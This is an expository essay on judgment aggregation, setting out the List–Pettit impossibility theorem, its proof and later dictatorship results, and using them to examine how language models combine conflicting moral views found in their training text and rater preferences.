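# Judgment aggregation and models trained on many people's moral judgments

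## How consistent moral views can add up to an inconsistent set

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments on several linked questions into a single set. Courts, expert panels and legislatures all face this problem, and researchers in economics, philosophy, law, political science and computer science have worked on it. It is hard because majority votes can produce a set of collective views that contradicts itself, even when each member's views are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no method of combining judgments that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid such contradictions. Language models raise the question in a new setting because they learn to produce text from the writing of many people who disagree about morality, yet they usually give one answer.

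Take a case that Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant argued over in the 1790s. A murderer comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. May you lie? Suppose that 100 authors have written about the case and that their views turn on three statements:

- P: The asker has no right to the truth.
- Q: Lying here prevents a serious wrong.
- C: Lying is permissible.

P and Q are moral premises, meaning considerations that bear on the case, and C is the moral verdict on it. All 100 authors agree that C holds exactly when P and Q both hold, but they disagree about the premises. Thirty-four accept both premises and therefore C. Another 33 accept only P. They think a murderer has forfeited any claim to an honest answer, but they doubt the lie would stop anything, since (as Kant pointed out) the friend may already have slipped out of the house, and the lie may send the murderer straight to him.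 The remaining 33 accept only Q. They expect the lie to work but think that everyone, including murderers, has a right to the truth.

| | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 authors | accept | accept | accept |
| 33 authors | accept | reject | reject |
| 33 authors | reject | accept | reject |
| Number accepting | 67 | 67 | 34 |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Each of the 100 authors has consistent views, and all of them agree that C follows from P and Q. But 67 accept P, 67 accept Q, and 66 reject C, so the majority position is to accept P and Q but reject C, which none of the authors does.

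This happens because the two majorities of 67 have only 34 members in common, the smallest overlap possible for two groups of 67 out of 100. If the same 67 people had accepted both premises, 67 would also have accepted the verdict C, and the majority views would have been consistent. Support for C can therefore be anywhere from 34 to 67 while support for P and Q stays the same, so it cannot be worked out from the popularity of each premise alone.

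### From a courtroom to any group that reasons together

The modern study of the puzzle began in legal scholarship, although List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, criticized theories of judging for assuming that one judge decides alone, when the most important courts sit in panels. They described a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge thinks the confession was coerced, another thinks the jury was improperly selected, and the third finds neither defect. If the panel votes on each ground separately, both grounds fail and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges would have reversed it.

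The better-known version is a contract case, which List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). A court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but there was no breach. Another thinks the behaviour would have been a breach, but that the contract was not valid. The third accepts both points. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, each issue passes by two to one and the defendant loses. The lying example has the same structure, with blocks of 34, 33 and 33 in place of the three judges.

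Kornhauser named the problem the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. Kornhauser and Sager wrote in *The Many as One* (2004) that the voting method makes no difference in most cases but decides who wins in the paradoxical ones. In 1993, they had proposed that judges should face this openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use.

Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) extends the problem beyond the courtroom. In its example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective, and then they split on those two questions as the judges did. The case requires no legal doctrine, only a group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, which is why Pettit preferred the word "discursive". He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox"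 because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. It must go against either the premises it has endorsed or what most of its members conclude. His later essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) extends the possibility to any group of three or more people and any set of two or more premises.

Adding premises can make the inconsistency worse, to the point where a group accepts every reason for an action that all its members oppose. List and Pettit add a further premise to the workplace case, that the members can bear the loss of pay, and suppose that each of three workers rejects a different premise. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

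The same pattern would be harmless if moral opinions were closer to tastes than to findings about a contract, as one might think they are. Suppose two friends out of three want to eat at the bistro, one for the food and the other because it is nearby. It would be odd to overrule them because they have no common reason. Kornhauser and Sager distinguished tastes from judgments in 1986. If I prefer meat and you prefer fish, neither of us is wrong, but if I say that meat is healthier and you say that fish is, at least one of us is wrong and we both have a reason to think again.

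They treated moral claims as judgments, because a person who holds that every human life is deeply and equally valuable thinks that someone who denies it is mistaken. For sceptics, they added that even if a person's basic values are arbitrary, claims of the form "given this value, that follows" are still open to correction. This weaker claim is enough for the lying example, where the conflict is about what follows from what.

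### The basic terms

The *agenda* is the set of propositions to be judged, together with their negations. Here it contains P, Q, C, not-P, not-Q and not-C. An author's *judgment set* contains every proposition on the agenda that the author accepts. The first block of authors has the set {P, Q, C}, the next has {P, not-Q, not-C}, and the last has {not-P, Q, not-C}. The *profile* is the list of all 100 authors' judgment sets.

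An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective judgment set. Majority voting on each proposition is one example, and letting one chosen author decide every proposition is another. Nobody has to administer the rule. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) include among their examples the informal ways groups of animals settle on a direction of travel, the merging of databases, and the merging of inputs from several AI agents.

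List and Pettit require three things of a rational judgment set. It should be *complete*, containing either the proposition or its negation for each proposition on the agenda. It should be *consistent*, which they define narrowly as never containing both a proposition and its negation. And it should be *deductively closed*, containing every proposition on the agenda that follows from those already accepted. The judgment set of each of the 100 authors meets all three requirements.

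The majority's set is {P, Q, not-C}. It is complete, and it is consistent in the narrow sense that it doesn't contain any proposition together with its negation. But it fails closure, because P and Q entail C, given the link that everyone accepts, and C is missing. Adding C would make the set inconsistent, since it would then contain both C and not-C. List's review uses a broader definition, on which a set is consistent only if all its members can be true together, and {P, Q, not-C} is inconsistent by that definition. Any set that meets all three of List and Pettit's requirements is also consistent in this broader sense. This is because a set whose members cannot all be true together entails everything, so closure would require it to contain both a proposition and its negation.

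Other rules have different problems. Suppose a proposition needs two-thirds support. P and Q pass with 67 votes each, C fails with 34, and not-C narrowly fails with 66. The group then accepts P and Q but neither C nor not-C, even though C follows from P and Q. Under a unanimity rule, the group accepts none of these propositions.

Replacing yes-or-no questions with numerical estimates doesn't help much either. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of their other two estimates, but the averages are inconsistent. The average output per worker, 103 thousand euros, times the average number of workers, 30 million, is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The medians of these estimates are inconsistent too.

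The lying example assumes that everyone accepts the link between P, Q and C, which may not be true in real moral disagreements. The inconsistency can also arise when people dispute the link, as Dietrich and List show with an example in which the link is itself put to a vote. Three climate experts vote on whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. One expert accepts all three claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The majority therefore accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which follows from them.

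Two aggregation rules avoid the inconsistency in the lying example by having the group vote on only some of the propositions. Under the *premise-based rule*, the group votes on P and Q, and the results determine the verdict. Both premises pass with 67 votes, so C follows, and the group's answer is that you may lie. Under the *verdict-based rule*, which the literature calls "conclusion-based", the group votes on C alone. C loses by 34 to 66, so the answer is that you may not. The group then has no collective view on P or on Q, though its verdict implies that they are not both true. The two rules therefore produce opposite answers to the murderer's question from the same 100 people's opinions. There are arguments for each rule.

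### How a language model comes by its moral answers

No one polls the authors of a language model's training text, but their opinions reach the model all the same, in two main stages.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers gather a very large body of text and have the model predict, piece by piece, how each passage continues. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Nobody marks the opinions in the text as right or wrong. If some passages condemn lying to the murderer at the door and others excuse it, the model predicts best when its probabilities reflect how often, and in what contexts, each view appears.

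A pretrained model continues text, and it will continue a bigoted rant as readily as a careful essay. Developers therefore train it further in several stages, together called post-training. One of these is *preference training*. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual method. The pretrained model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one. Their choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r. The method assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers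 with higher scores. If 66 raters in 100 prefer the answer that condemns the lie, the formula fits their choices with a gap of about 0.66 points. Each answer gets only one score, so the 34 dissenters affect only the size of the gap.

In practice, preference training is one of several components of post-training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some developers also use other models in place of human raters, though according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) those models are simulating human labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a crawler that collects text from public websites, crowd workers who do "preference selection", and post-training towards the values in a written constitution. Far fewer people wrote the constitution than wrote the web, so not everything in such a model's morality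 comes from pooling many people's opinions.

Still, pretraining seems to have a lasting effect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and finds that internal patterns corresponding to five kinds of moral concern, including care and fairness, already exist after pretraining. Post-training changes their strength and arrangement.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the reward models themselves. One developer had trained two of these on the same human preferences, starting from a version of Google's Gemma for one and Meta's Llama for the other, both of which had already had some post-training. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the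 Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. Because the models were scoring single words rather than verdicts on hard cases, this is better evidence that pretraining shapes a model's values than of how it shapes any particular judgment.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looks at moral answers more directly. Its case study searches the publicly searchable training data of OLMo-2-32B for documents that share phrases with the model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. The 96.4% figure probably overstates pretraining's influence on the answers, because there is far more pretraining text and a document can share wording with an answer without having influenced it.

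## The List–Pettit theorem and its proof

Pretraining is not a majority vote, so the inconsistency in the lying example would matter little for language models if other ways of combining judgments avoided it. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule that shares three features with majority voting can avoid it. These features are common, and are found in a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule, and even a rule under which the minority always wins.

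### The statement

The theorem concerns a group of at least two people and an agenda that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and "not (P and Q)". P and Q are atomic propositions, meaning they contain no connectives such as "and" or "not", and a person can accept or reject them in any combination. The lying example has this form because the agreed link lets C stand in for "P and Q". List notes that the result also holds if the agenda has "P or Q" or "if P, then Q" instead of "P and Q".

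List and Pettit impose three conditions on the rule. The first, *universal domain*, requires the rule to return a result for every possible profile in which each person's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A rule that worked only for some patterns of disagreement would be of limited use, since a court, for example, must decide a case however its judges disagree. Real people's judgments often don't meet these standards, but assuming that they do makes the theorem stronger, because a rule that fails for perfectly rational members also fails for any wider range of members that includes them.

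*Anonymity* means that swapping people's judgment sets never changes the result. The result may depend on 67 authors accepting P, but not on which 67 they are.

*Systematicity* requires a single function f to determine the group's judgment on every proposition in every profile. The input to f is a list with a 1 for each person who accepts the proposition and a 0 for each person who doesn't. The output is 1 if the group accepts the proposition and 0 if it doesn't.

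List separates systematicity into two demands. *Independence* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on who accepts that proposition. *Neutrality* requires the group to apply the same standard to every proposition. One argument for independence, reported by Mongin (2018) in *Judgment Aggregation*, is that it limits manipulation, because whoever draws up the agenda cannot change the group's judgment on P by adding or removing other questions. The case for neutrality is weaker. List and Pettit defend it as even-handedness between propositions but concede that systematicity as a whole is demanding, and Mongin thinks systematicity has little to recommend it beyond the fact that many voting rules satisfy it. A group might well want to require more agreement to permit something than to forbid it, and neutrality rules that out.

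The group's judgment set, like each member's, must be complete, consistent and deductively closed. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces such a set.

### The proof

Suppose some rule did all this. By systematicity, the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on its list of ones and zeros. By anonymity, shuffling the people, and with them the entries in the list, doesn't change the judgment. Any two lists with the same number of ones are shuffled versions of each other, so the judgment depends only on how many people accept the proposition. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither, even when the supporters are different people.

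Now take three people with the following views.

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Person 2 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Person 3 | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each person is rational, so under universal domain the rule must return a result. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group accepts either all three or none.

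Suppose the group accepts P, Q and "not both". P and Q entail "P and Q", so by deductive closure the group also accepts "P and Q". But "not both" is the negation of "P and Q", so the group's judgments are inconsistent.

Suppose instead that the group accepts none of the three. Completeness requires it to accept either "P and Q" or "not both". It has not accepted "not both", so it must accept "P and Q". But "P and Q" entails P, so by closure the group accepts P, which contradicts the supposition. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such rule exists for three people.

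Familiar rules fail on this profile. As in the lying example, majority voting produces contradictory judgments and unanimity accepts nothing. The minority rule also produces contradictory judgments, because it accepts "P and Q", not-P and not-Q, which have one supporter each.

For a larger odd-numbered group, the proof adds people in pairs. One member of each pair accepts P, Q and "P and Q", and the other accepts not-P, not-Q and "not both". Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to "not both", so the three totals stay equal and the same argument applies. In a group of 101, P, Q and "not both" each have 51 supporters.

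The argument for even-numbered groups is shorter. With two people, one accepts "P and Q" and the other accepts "not both". With four, the three people in the table are joined by someone who agrees with person 1, which makes two against two, and each further pair adds one person to each side. "P and Q" and "not both" then have equal support, so a rule that treats all people and all propositions alike must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. This failure is unsurprising because the group is tied. List and Pettit point out that their result goes further, because it also covers odd-numbered groups, where no ties can arise if each person's judgments are complete and consistent.

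### One bad profile is enough

If one of the 34 authors who accept both premises is removed from the lying example, three blocks of 33 remain, and P, Q and not-C have 66 supporters each. The proof then applies with not-C in place of "not both", so no rule that meets the three conditions can return a rational judgment set for those 99 authors.

With all 100 authors, P and Q have 67 supporters each and not-C has 66, so the argument applies only to rules that treat 66 supporters the same as 67, as majority voting does. It does not rule out a contrived rule under which a proposition passes with 67 or 34 supporters but fails with 66 or 33. The group would then accept P, Q and C, which is a rational set. But the same rule would produce an irrational set on some other profile of 100 authors, such as one in which exactly half accept C.

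For each size of group, the theorem shows that there is at least one profile on which every rule of this kind fails, but it doesn't follow that the rules fail on most profiles. For example, majority voting among an odd number of people is always consistent when the group has what List and Pettit call unidimensional alignment. This means that the people can be lined up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side of its opponents. How often the bad profiles occur is an empirical question about the people concerned, which the theorem doesn't answer.

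### What the totals leave out

In their later comparison with Arrow's theorem, List and Pettit trace the problem to counting only how many people support each proposition. In the lying example, the totals were 67 for P, 67 for Q and 34 for C. A different 100 authors would give the same totals if 66 accepted P and Q but rejected C, one accepted all three, and 33 rejected both premises but accepted C. Ninety-nine of these authors would violate the link between the premises and the verdict, so an inconsistent group view would be unsurprising. A rule that uses only the totals can't distinguish this group from the original, consistent authors, so it must give the same result for both.

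List and Pettit offer two ways to interpret this. One can keep the conditions and treat the loss of information as the explanation of the paradox. Or one can conclude, as the mathematician Donald Saari did about voting on preferences, that the conditions were a bad idea, because a procedure that ignores whether its inputs are consistent can't be expected to produce consistent outputs. Saari's view seems right for anyone who is free to choose the rule and mainly wants a consistent result. The best reason to resist it is some other benefit of the conditions, such as the protection against manipulation that independence offers.

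### Six ways out

Since the conditions cannot all hold together, a group that wants to combine its members' judgments has to give up at least one of them. List and Pettit review six options, one for each of the three conditions on the rule and each of the three requirements on the result.

| Condition relaxed | What the group does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Brings its members' views closer together, perhaps through discussion, until majority voting works | A guaranteed answer when they still disagree in awkward ways |
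| Anonymity | Lets one person, or a small body, decide | Equal weight for every member |
| Systematicity | Votes on some propositions and derives the rest from them | The majority's say on the propositions it derives |
| Completeness | Accepts only propositions with special support, such as unanimity | An answer to many of its questions |
| Consistency | Accepts what the majority accepts and everything that follows from it | A coherent position, since it may hold both C and not-C |
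| Deductive closure | Accepts what the majority accepts but not what follows from it | Any commitment to the implications of its own views |

List and Pettit reject giving up consistency or closure because they can't see how such irrational judgments could guide action. Giving up completeness is more defensible but often impractical, since a group that acts only on near-unanimity would get little done. Supermajority thresholds short of unanimity can also prevent contradictions, but they have a similar drawback. A group can give up anonymity without becoming a full dictatorship. For example, it could let a chair step in only when the members' votes conflict, although this would also violate systematicity.

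The premise-based rule gives up systematicity, and so do sequential rules, which settle propositions one at a time in a fixed order. It is hard to agree on which propositions come first, because logic doesn't mark some as premises and others as conclusions. An author who is certain that lying to the murderer is wrong may start there and infer that one of the premises must be false. In his review, List nevertheless judges that relaxing independence is arguably the most compelling way to escape the impossibility, and most of the theorems since 2002 concern how much of systematicity a group has to give up.

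### Unequal weights do not help

Dropping anonymity while keeping the other conditions leaves only *dictatorships*, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed person. Pauly and van Hees (2006) proved this in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* for the kind of agenda that List and Pettit considered, assuming that the rule meets universal domain and systematicity and always gives a rational result. Anonymity looks like the easiest condition to drop because many groups give some members more weight than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to their holdings, and one could likewise count some authors more heavily than others. Under the theorem, however, such a weighting meets the remaining conditions only if one person's judgments always decide the result.

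Even the slightest departure from equality leads to a dictator because of how coalitions overlap. A version of the argument in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) shows this in a few steps for the lying example. A set of authors is a winning coalition if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those authors accept it. By systematicity, a coalition that wins for one proposition wins for every proposition. We also assume that the group accepts whatever everyone accepts, so all 100 authors together form a winning coalition.

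When a coalition of authors accepts C and all the others accept not-C, the group must accept exactly one of the two. So either the coalition or the remaining authors win, but not both, and this holds for any coalition.

A winning coalition also keeps winning when more people join it. Suppose the members of a winning coalition accept P, Q and C, the newcomers accept only P, and everyone else accepts only Q. The group accepts C, because a winning coalition supports it, and must therefore accept P. The supporters of P are the original members plus the newcomers, so this larger coalition also wins.

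The key step is to show that the overlap of any two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. Suppose the people who belong to both coalitions accept P, Q and C, the other members of the first accept only P, and everyone else accepts only Q. The supporters of P are the whole first coalition, so the group accepts P. The supporters of Q include the whole second coalition, so the group accepts Q too. The group must then accept C. Only the people in the overlap accept C, so the overlap is a winning coalition.

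The lying example follows this pattern. If the 67 authors who accept P and the 67 who accept Q are both winning coalitions, then the 34 who accept both must be one too. Majority voting fails this requirement because it counts each group of 67 as winning but not the 34.

Repeating the step shows that the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition. The overlap has at least one member, because all the authors together win and so the empty coalition loses. For any member of the overlap, the coalition of all the other authors lacks that person and so cannot win, which means the person alone must win. Every larger coalition that contains the person wins too, and no coalition without the person does, so this one author decides every question. Any weighted vote either amounts to such a dictatorship or fails on some profile.

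Dietrich and List extend the result to any "minimally connected" agenda. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true together but removing any one makes the rest consistent. A minimally connected agenda has such a set with at least three members, and also has one that becomes consistent if one negates some even number of its members. The set {P, Q, not-C} meets both conditions. Any two of its members can be true together, and negating P and Q gives {not-P, not-Q, not-C}, which is consistent.

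Dietrich and List find that dropping the unanimity assumption allows only one other kind of rule, an "inverse dictatorship", in which the group always accepts the opposite of what one fixed person accepts. This rule doesn't work for the lying example, because if that person accepted P, not-Q and not-C, the group would accept not-P, Q and C, which violates the link.

The agenda condition is also exact for finite agendas and groups of at least three, meaning that other rules work for agendas that fail it. For example, suppose that the only links on an agenda are of the form "P if and only if Q". An odd-numbered group can then accept each proposition that an odd number of its members accept, and its judgments will always be consistent. This rule is unattractive, but it shows that the impossibility depends on what kind of links an agenda has, as well as on whether it has any.

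### Different standards for different propositions

A group could also keep independence and drop neutrality, which lets it set a different standard for each proposition. In the lying example, suppose the group accepts P only if every author accepts it, otherwise accepts not-P, and treats Q and C in the same way. All the authors accept C exactly when all of them accept both P and Q, so the group's judgments are always consistent with the link. The rule works for every profile, gives each author equal weight and settles each proposition by its own support. The theorem doesn't rule it out because it isn't neutral, since P needs 100 supporters and not-P needs only one. For the 100 authors, the rule gives not-P, not-Q and not-C, so the group rejects both premises even though 67 authors accept each of them.

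This escape depends on everyone accepting the link, "C if and only if both P and Q". Suppose that the link is also on the agenda and needs unanimous support, and that one of the 34 authors who accepted C now rejects both C and the link. None of P, Q, C and the link then has unanimous support, so the group rejects all four. But if P, Q and C are all false, the link, read as an ordinary "if and only if", is true, so the group's judgments are inconsistent.

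The two agendas differ in whether they are path-connected. A proposition A *conditionally entails* a proposition B if A, together with further propositions on the agenda, entails B, and those further propositions are consistent with A being true and, separately, with B being false. For instance, P conditionally entails C with the help of Q. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

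When everyone takes the linking rule for granted, the lying agenda is not path-connected. A chain can run from not-P to not-C, and from there to not-Q or back to not-P, but no chain leads from any of these negative propositions to a positive one. Mongin uses the court example to show that the agenda becomes path-connected when the group also decides on the linking rule.

Dietrich and List proved that independence can replace systematicity for agendas that are both minimally connected and path-connected. For these agendas, any rule that satisfies universal domain and independence, always gives a rational result and never goes against a unanimous judgment is a dictatorship, whether or not the group sets the same standard for every proposition. Authors who disagree about a case often also disagree about what follows from what, and the stronger theorem applies in that situation.

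Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, and separately Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, identified exactly which agendas have this problem. Mongin groups their results together as the "canonical theorem". Nehring and Puppe add a condition called monotonicity, under which a proposition the group accepts stays accepted if one more person supports it. With that condition, dictatorships are the only rules left if and only if the agenda is path-connected. Dokow and Holzman drop monotonicity but also require the agenda to contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. Their "only if" holds for groups of three or more.

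An agenda that is not path-connected allows some rule other than dictatorship, but perhaps not a good one. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, warn that the possible rules include local dictatorships, in which one person decides a particular proposition.

Majority voting is safest when the propositions on the agenda conflict only in pairs, as "lying is always wrong" and "lying to a murderer is permissible" do. If a majority accepted each of these, at least one person would belong to both majorities and so hold inconsistent views. Majority voting among rational people therefore cannot produce this kind of contradiction. List and Puppe report Nehring and Puppe's result that, with an odd number of people, majority voting always gives a rational outcome exactly when every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has just two members. The earlier lying example fails this condition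 because its conflict takes three propositions.

According to List's review, if the group gives up completeness but keeps deductive closure, the theorems that otherwise allow only dictatorships allow only *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what all the members of some fixed subgroup accept. A dictatorship is an oligarchy of one, and the unanimity rule is the case where the subgroup includes everyone. Ordinary supermajority rules become available only if the group gives up deductive closure as well.

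Franz Dietrich and Mongin proved a similar result about the premise-based rule. They require independence only for the premises, but they still require the group to respect unanimous judgments on every proposition, including the verdict. If the agenda's premises are richly enough connected, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator over the premises. With two premises and an agreed link, as in the lying example, majority voting on the premises never leads the group to accept a verdict that everyone rejects, because the two majorities overlap. With three premises it can, as when the workers all opposed the pay sacrifice but a majority accepted each of its three premises.

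### The relation to Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a similar theorem about preferences in 1951. It starts from a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. One person prefers x to y and y to z, another prefers y to z and z to x, and a third prefers z to x and x to y. By two votes to one, the group prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which goes round in a circle. Arrow showed that with three or more options no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions:

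- It works for every combination of rankings.
- It ranks x above y whenever everyone does.
- It bases the group's ranking of x and y only on how each person ranks those two.
- It does not make anyone a dictator.

List and Pettit's theorem closely resembles Arrow's, but they compared the two and concluded that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other. Their theorem assumes anonymity, where Arrow needs only the absence of a dictator, and systematicity, where he needs only independence. However, Arrow also assumes that the group respects unanimous preferences, an assumption List and Pettit do not make.

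A ranking is a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y", linked by the requirement that rankings contain no cycles. Condorcet's cycle is then a discursive dilemma about three linked propositions. Dietrich and List later showed that with three or more options the agenda of such judgments is both minimally connected and path-connected, so Arrow's theorem follows from their own. Their derivation covers strict rankings, in which nobody is indifferent between two options. Mongin notes that the full version, which allows indifference, also follows, but only indirectly.

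Going the other way, from judgments to preferences, is harder. One could treat each complete judgment set as an option and each person's own judgment set as their favourite. But we can't tell from the judgments how the person ranks the other options, and Arrow's framework requires this information. List and Pettit show that the missing rankings matter by giving the three judges in the contract case full rankings of the possible pairs of answers to the two legal questions. With these rankings, one pair beats every other pair in a head-to-head vote, so there is no Condorcet circle, but voting on each question and on liability still produces an inconsistent result.

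## Who votes, on what, and what counts as the result when a model is trained

List and Pettit's theorem concerns a group with known members, such as a court, that answers a fixed list of questions and ends up with one set of answers. Pretraining starts with a body of text and ends with a program that can produce more of it, so to apply the theorem one must first decide what counts as a voter, an agenda and a collective judgment set. On some readings of these terms, the inconsistency in the lying example never arises.

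In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI system to follow. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the system, because building it requires making them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, which in effect gave them the vote, and they soon taught it obscenities. Pretraining involves the same decisions, though developers may make some of them without noticing.

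### The voters and the agenda

The people who wrote the training text are the natural voters, since they hold the moral views. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a simple account of where this text comes from. Agents in a population have various beliefs and desires, and each forms an intention to communicate something, which leads to a piece of text. A language model learns a smoothed version of the resulting mixture. On this account the voter is a person at a particular moment, so someone who changed their mind about lying may have voted on both sides.

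However, a model is trained on text, so people who write more have more influence on it. Suppose that the 33 authors who accept only P write three essays each and everyone else writes one. Of the 166 essays, 133 (80%) accept P, 67 (40%) accept Q and 34 (20%) accept C. The majority of essays now take the consistent position of accepting P and rejecting Q and C, although none of the 100 people has changed their mind. Long essays would also have more weight than short ones if we counted tokens, the pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. To keep the example simple, assume that each author writes one essay and that all the essays are the same length. The share of authors who accept a statement, its *vote ratio*, then equals the share of the text that accepts it.

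In preference training, the raters are the voters. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) report that developers have recruited raters through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They point out that fitting one reward model to the choices of diverse raters already aggregates their preferences, in a way that is hard to inspect. Raters usually compare whole answers rather than accept or reject individual propositions, so judgment aggregation fits pretraining more closely than preference training.

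Nobody sets the agenda for pretraining in advance. The people who wrote the training text chose whatever topics interested them, and the agenda takes shape only when a user asks the model about some linked propositions. Most of these writers have said nothing about most of those propositions, and some questions have no votes at all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that for many open-ended questions it's unclear whether there are any data on how often people give each response. A model will still answer a moral question that no writer has considered, but it does so by extrapolating from views on other questions, and the comparison with voting is much weaker there.

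### Why prediction follows the frequencies

During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that the 100 essays all reach a point where the next word is either "permissible" or "wrong", and that nothing earlier in the essays distinguishes them. Thirty-four continue with "permissible". If the model gives that word probability q, its average penalty is

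−0.34 ln q − 0.66 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.64, when q = 0.34. A model that gives each word an even chance has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that puts almost all its probability on the majority's word, with q = 0.01, has an average penalty of 1.57, because the penalty is large for each of the 34 essays where it is confidently wrong.

The aggregation rule depends on the penalty. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, counting "permissible" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the average penalty would be 0.34 + 0.32q, which is lowest at q = 0. The model would then do best by predicting the majority's verdict every time, as in a majority vote. With the logarithmic penalty, it does best by setting q to the minority's actual share.

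In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) state the general result that minimising the average penalty is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. With enough data and complete training, the probabilities would match the frequencies.

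Real training falls short of this ideal, but there is some evidence that pretrained models come fairly close. A model that has learned how people write should predict human replies about as well as its own. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with the same models after further training as assistants, using five collections of conversations. The pretrained models predicted human replies and their own almost equally well, while the assistants predicted their own replies much better than human ones. The conversations weren't about moral dilemmas, but the result suggests that frequencies learned in pretraining may not survive later training.

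The relevant frequencies also depend on the context, because a model predicts how texts that begin in a certain way will continue. If c is the context, u the continuation and z the kind of author, the target is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

Each kind of author thus counts in proportion to how likely such an author is to be writing in that context. A question phrased as in a Kant seminar gives the authors different weights from one phrased as in a thriller forum. For the lying example, we assume a neutral wording that gives all 100 authors equal weight.

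### When the result is a set of probabilities

One could take the model's probabilities themselves as the result. In the lying example they are 0.67 for P, 0.67 for Q and 0.34 for C. These are the averages if each author assigns probability 1 to whatever they accept and 0 to whatever they reject. Averaging people's probabilities, with equal or unequal weights, is called *linear pooling*.

The three numbers are coherent, because they would follow from a 34% chance that both premises are true, a 33% chance that only P is, and a 33% chance that only Q is. The figure for C is the lowest compatible with 0.67 for each premise.

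List and Pettit make clear that this reading falls outside the theorem. They distinguish combining credences, or degrees of confidence, from combining judgments, which they treat as always on or off. Someone who judges that C is 34% probable fully accepts a claim about probability rather than partially accepting C.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved a theorem about linear pooling in 1980, as did Kevin McConway in 1981. Dietrich and List (2014) state it in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Suppose the group's probability for each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and when all members have identical opinions, the group adopts them. If there are more than two possible states of the world, the only pooling methods that meet these conditions are weighted averages in which each person's weight is the same for every event.

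The weights can't vary from one proposition to another. Suppose someone thinks the 34 authors who accept both premises are especially wise about verdicts, and gives them 70% of the weight on C but only the usual 34% on P and Q. C then gets a probability of 0.70 and P only 0.67. But C entails P, so C can't be more probable than P.

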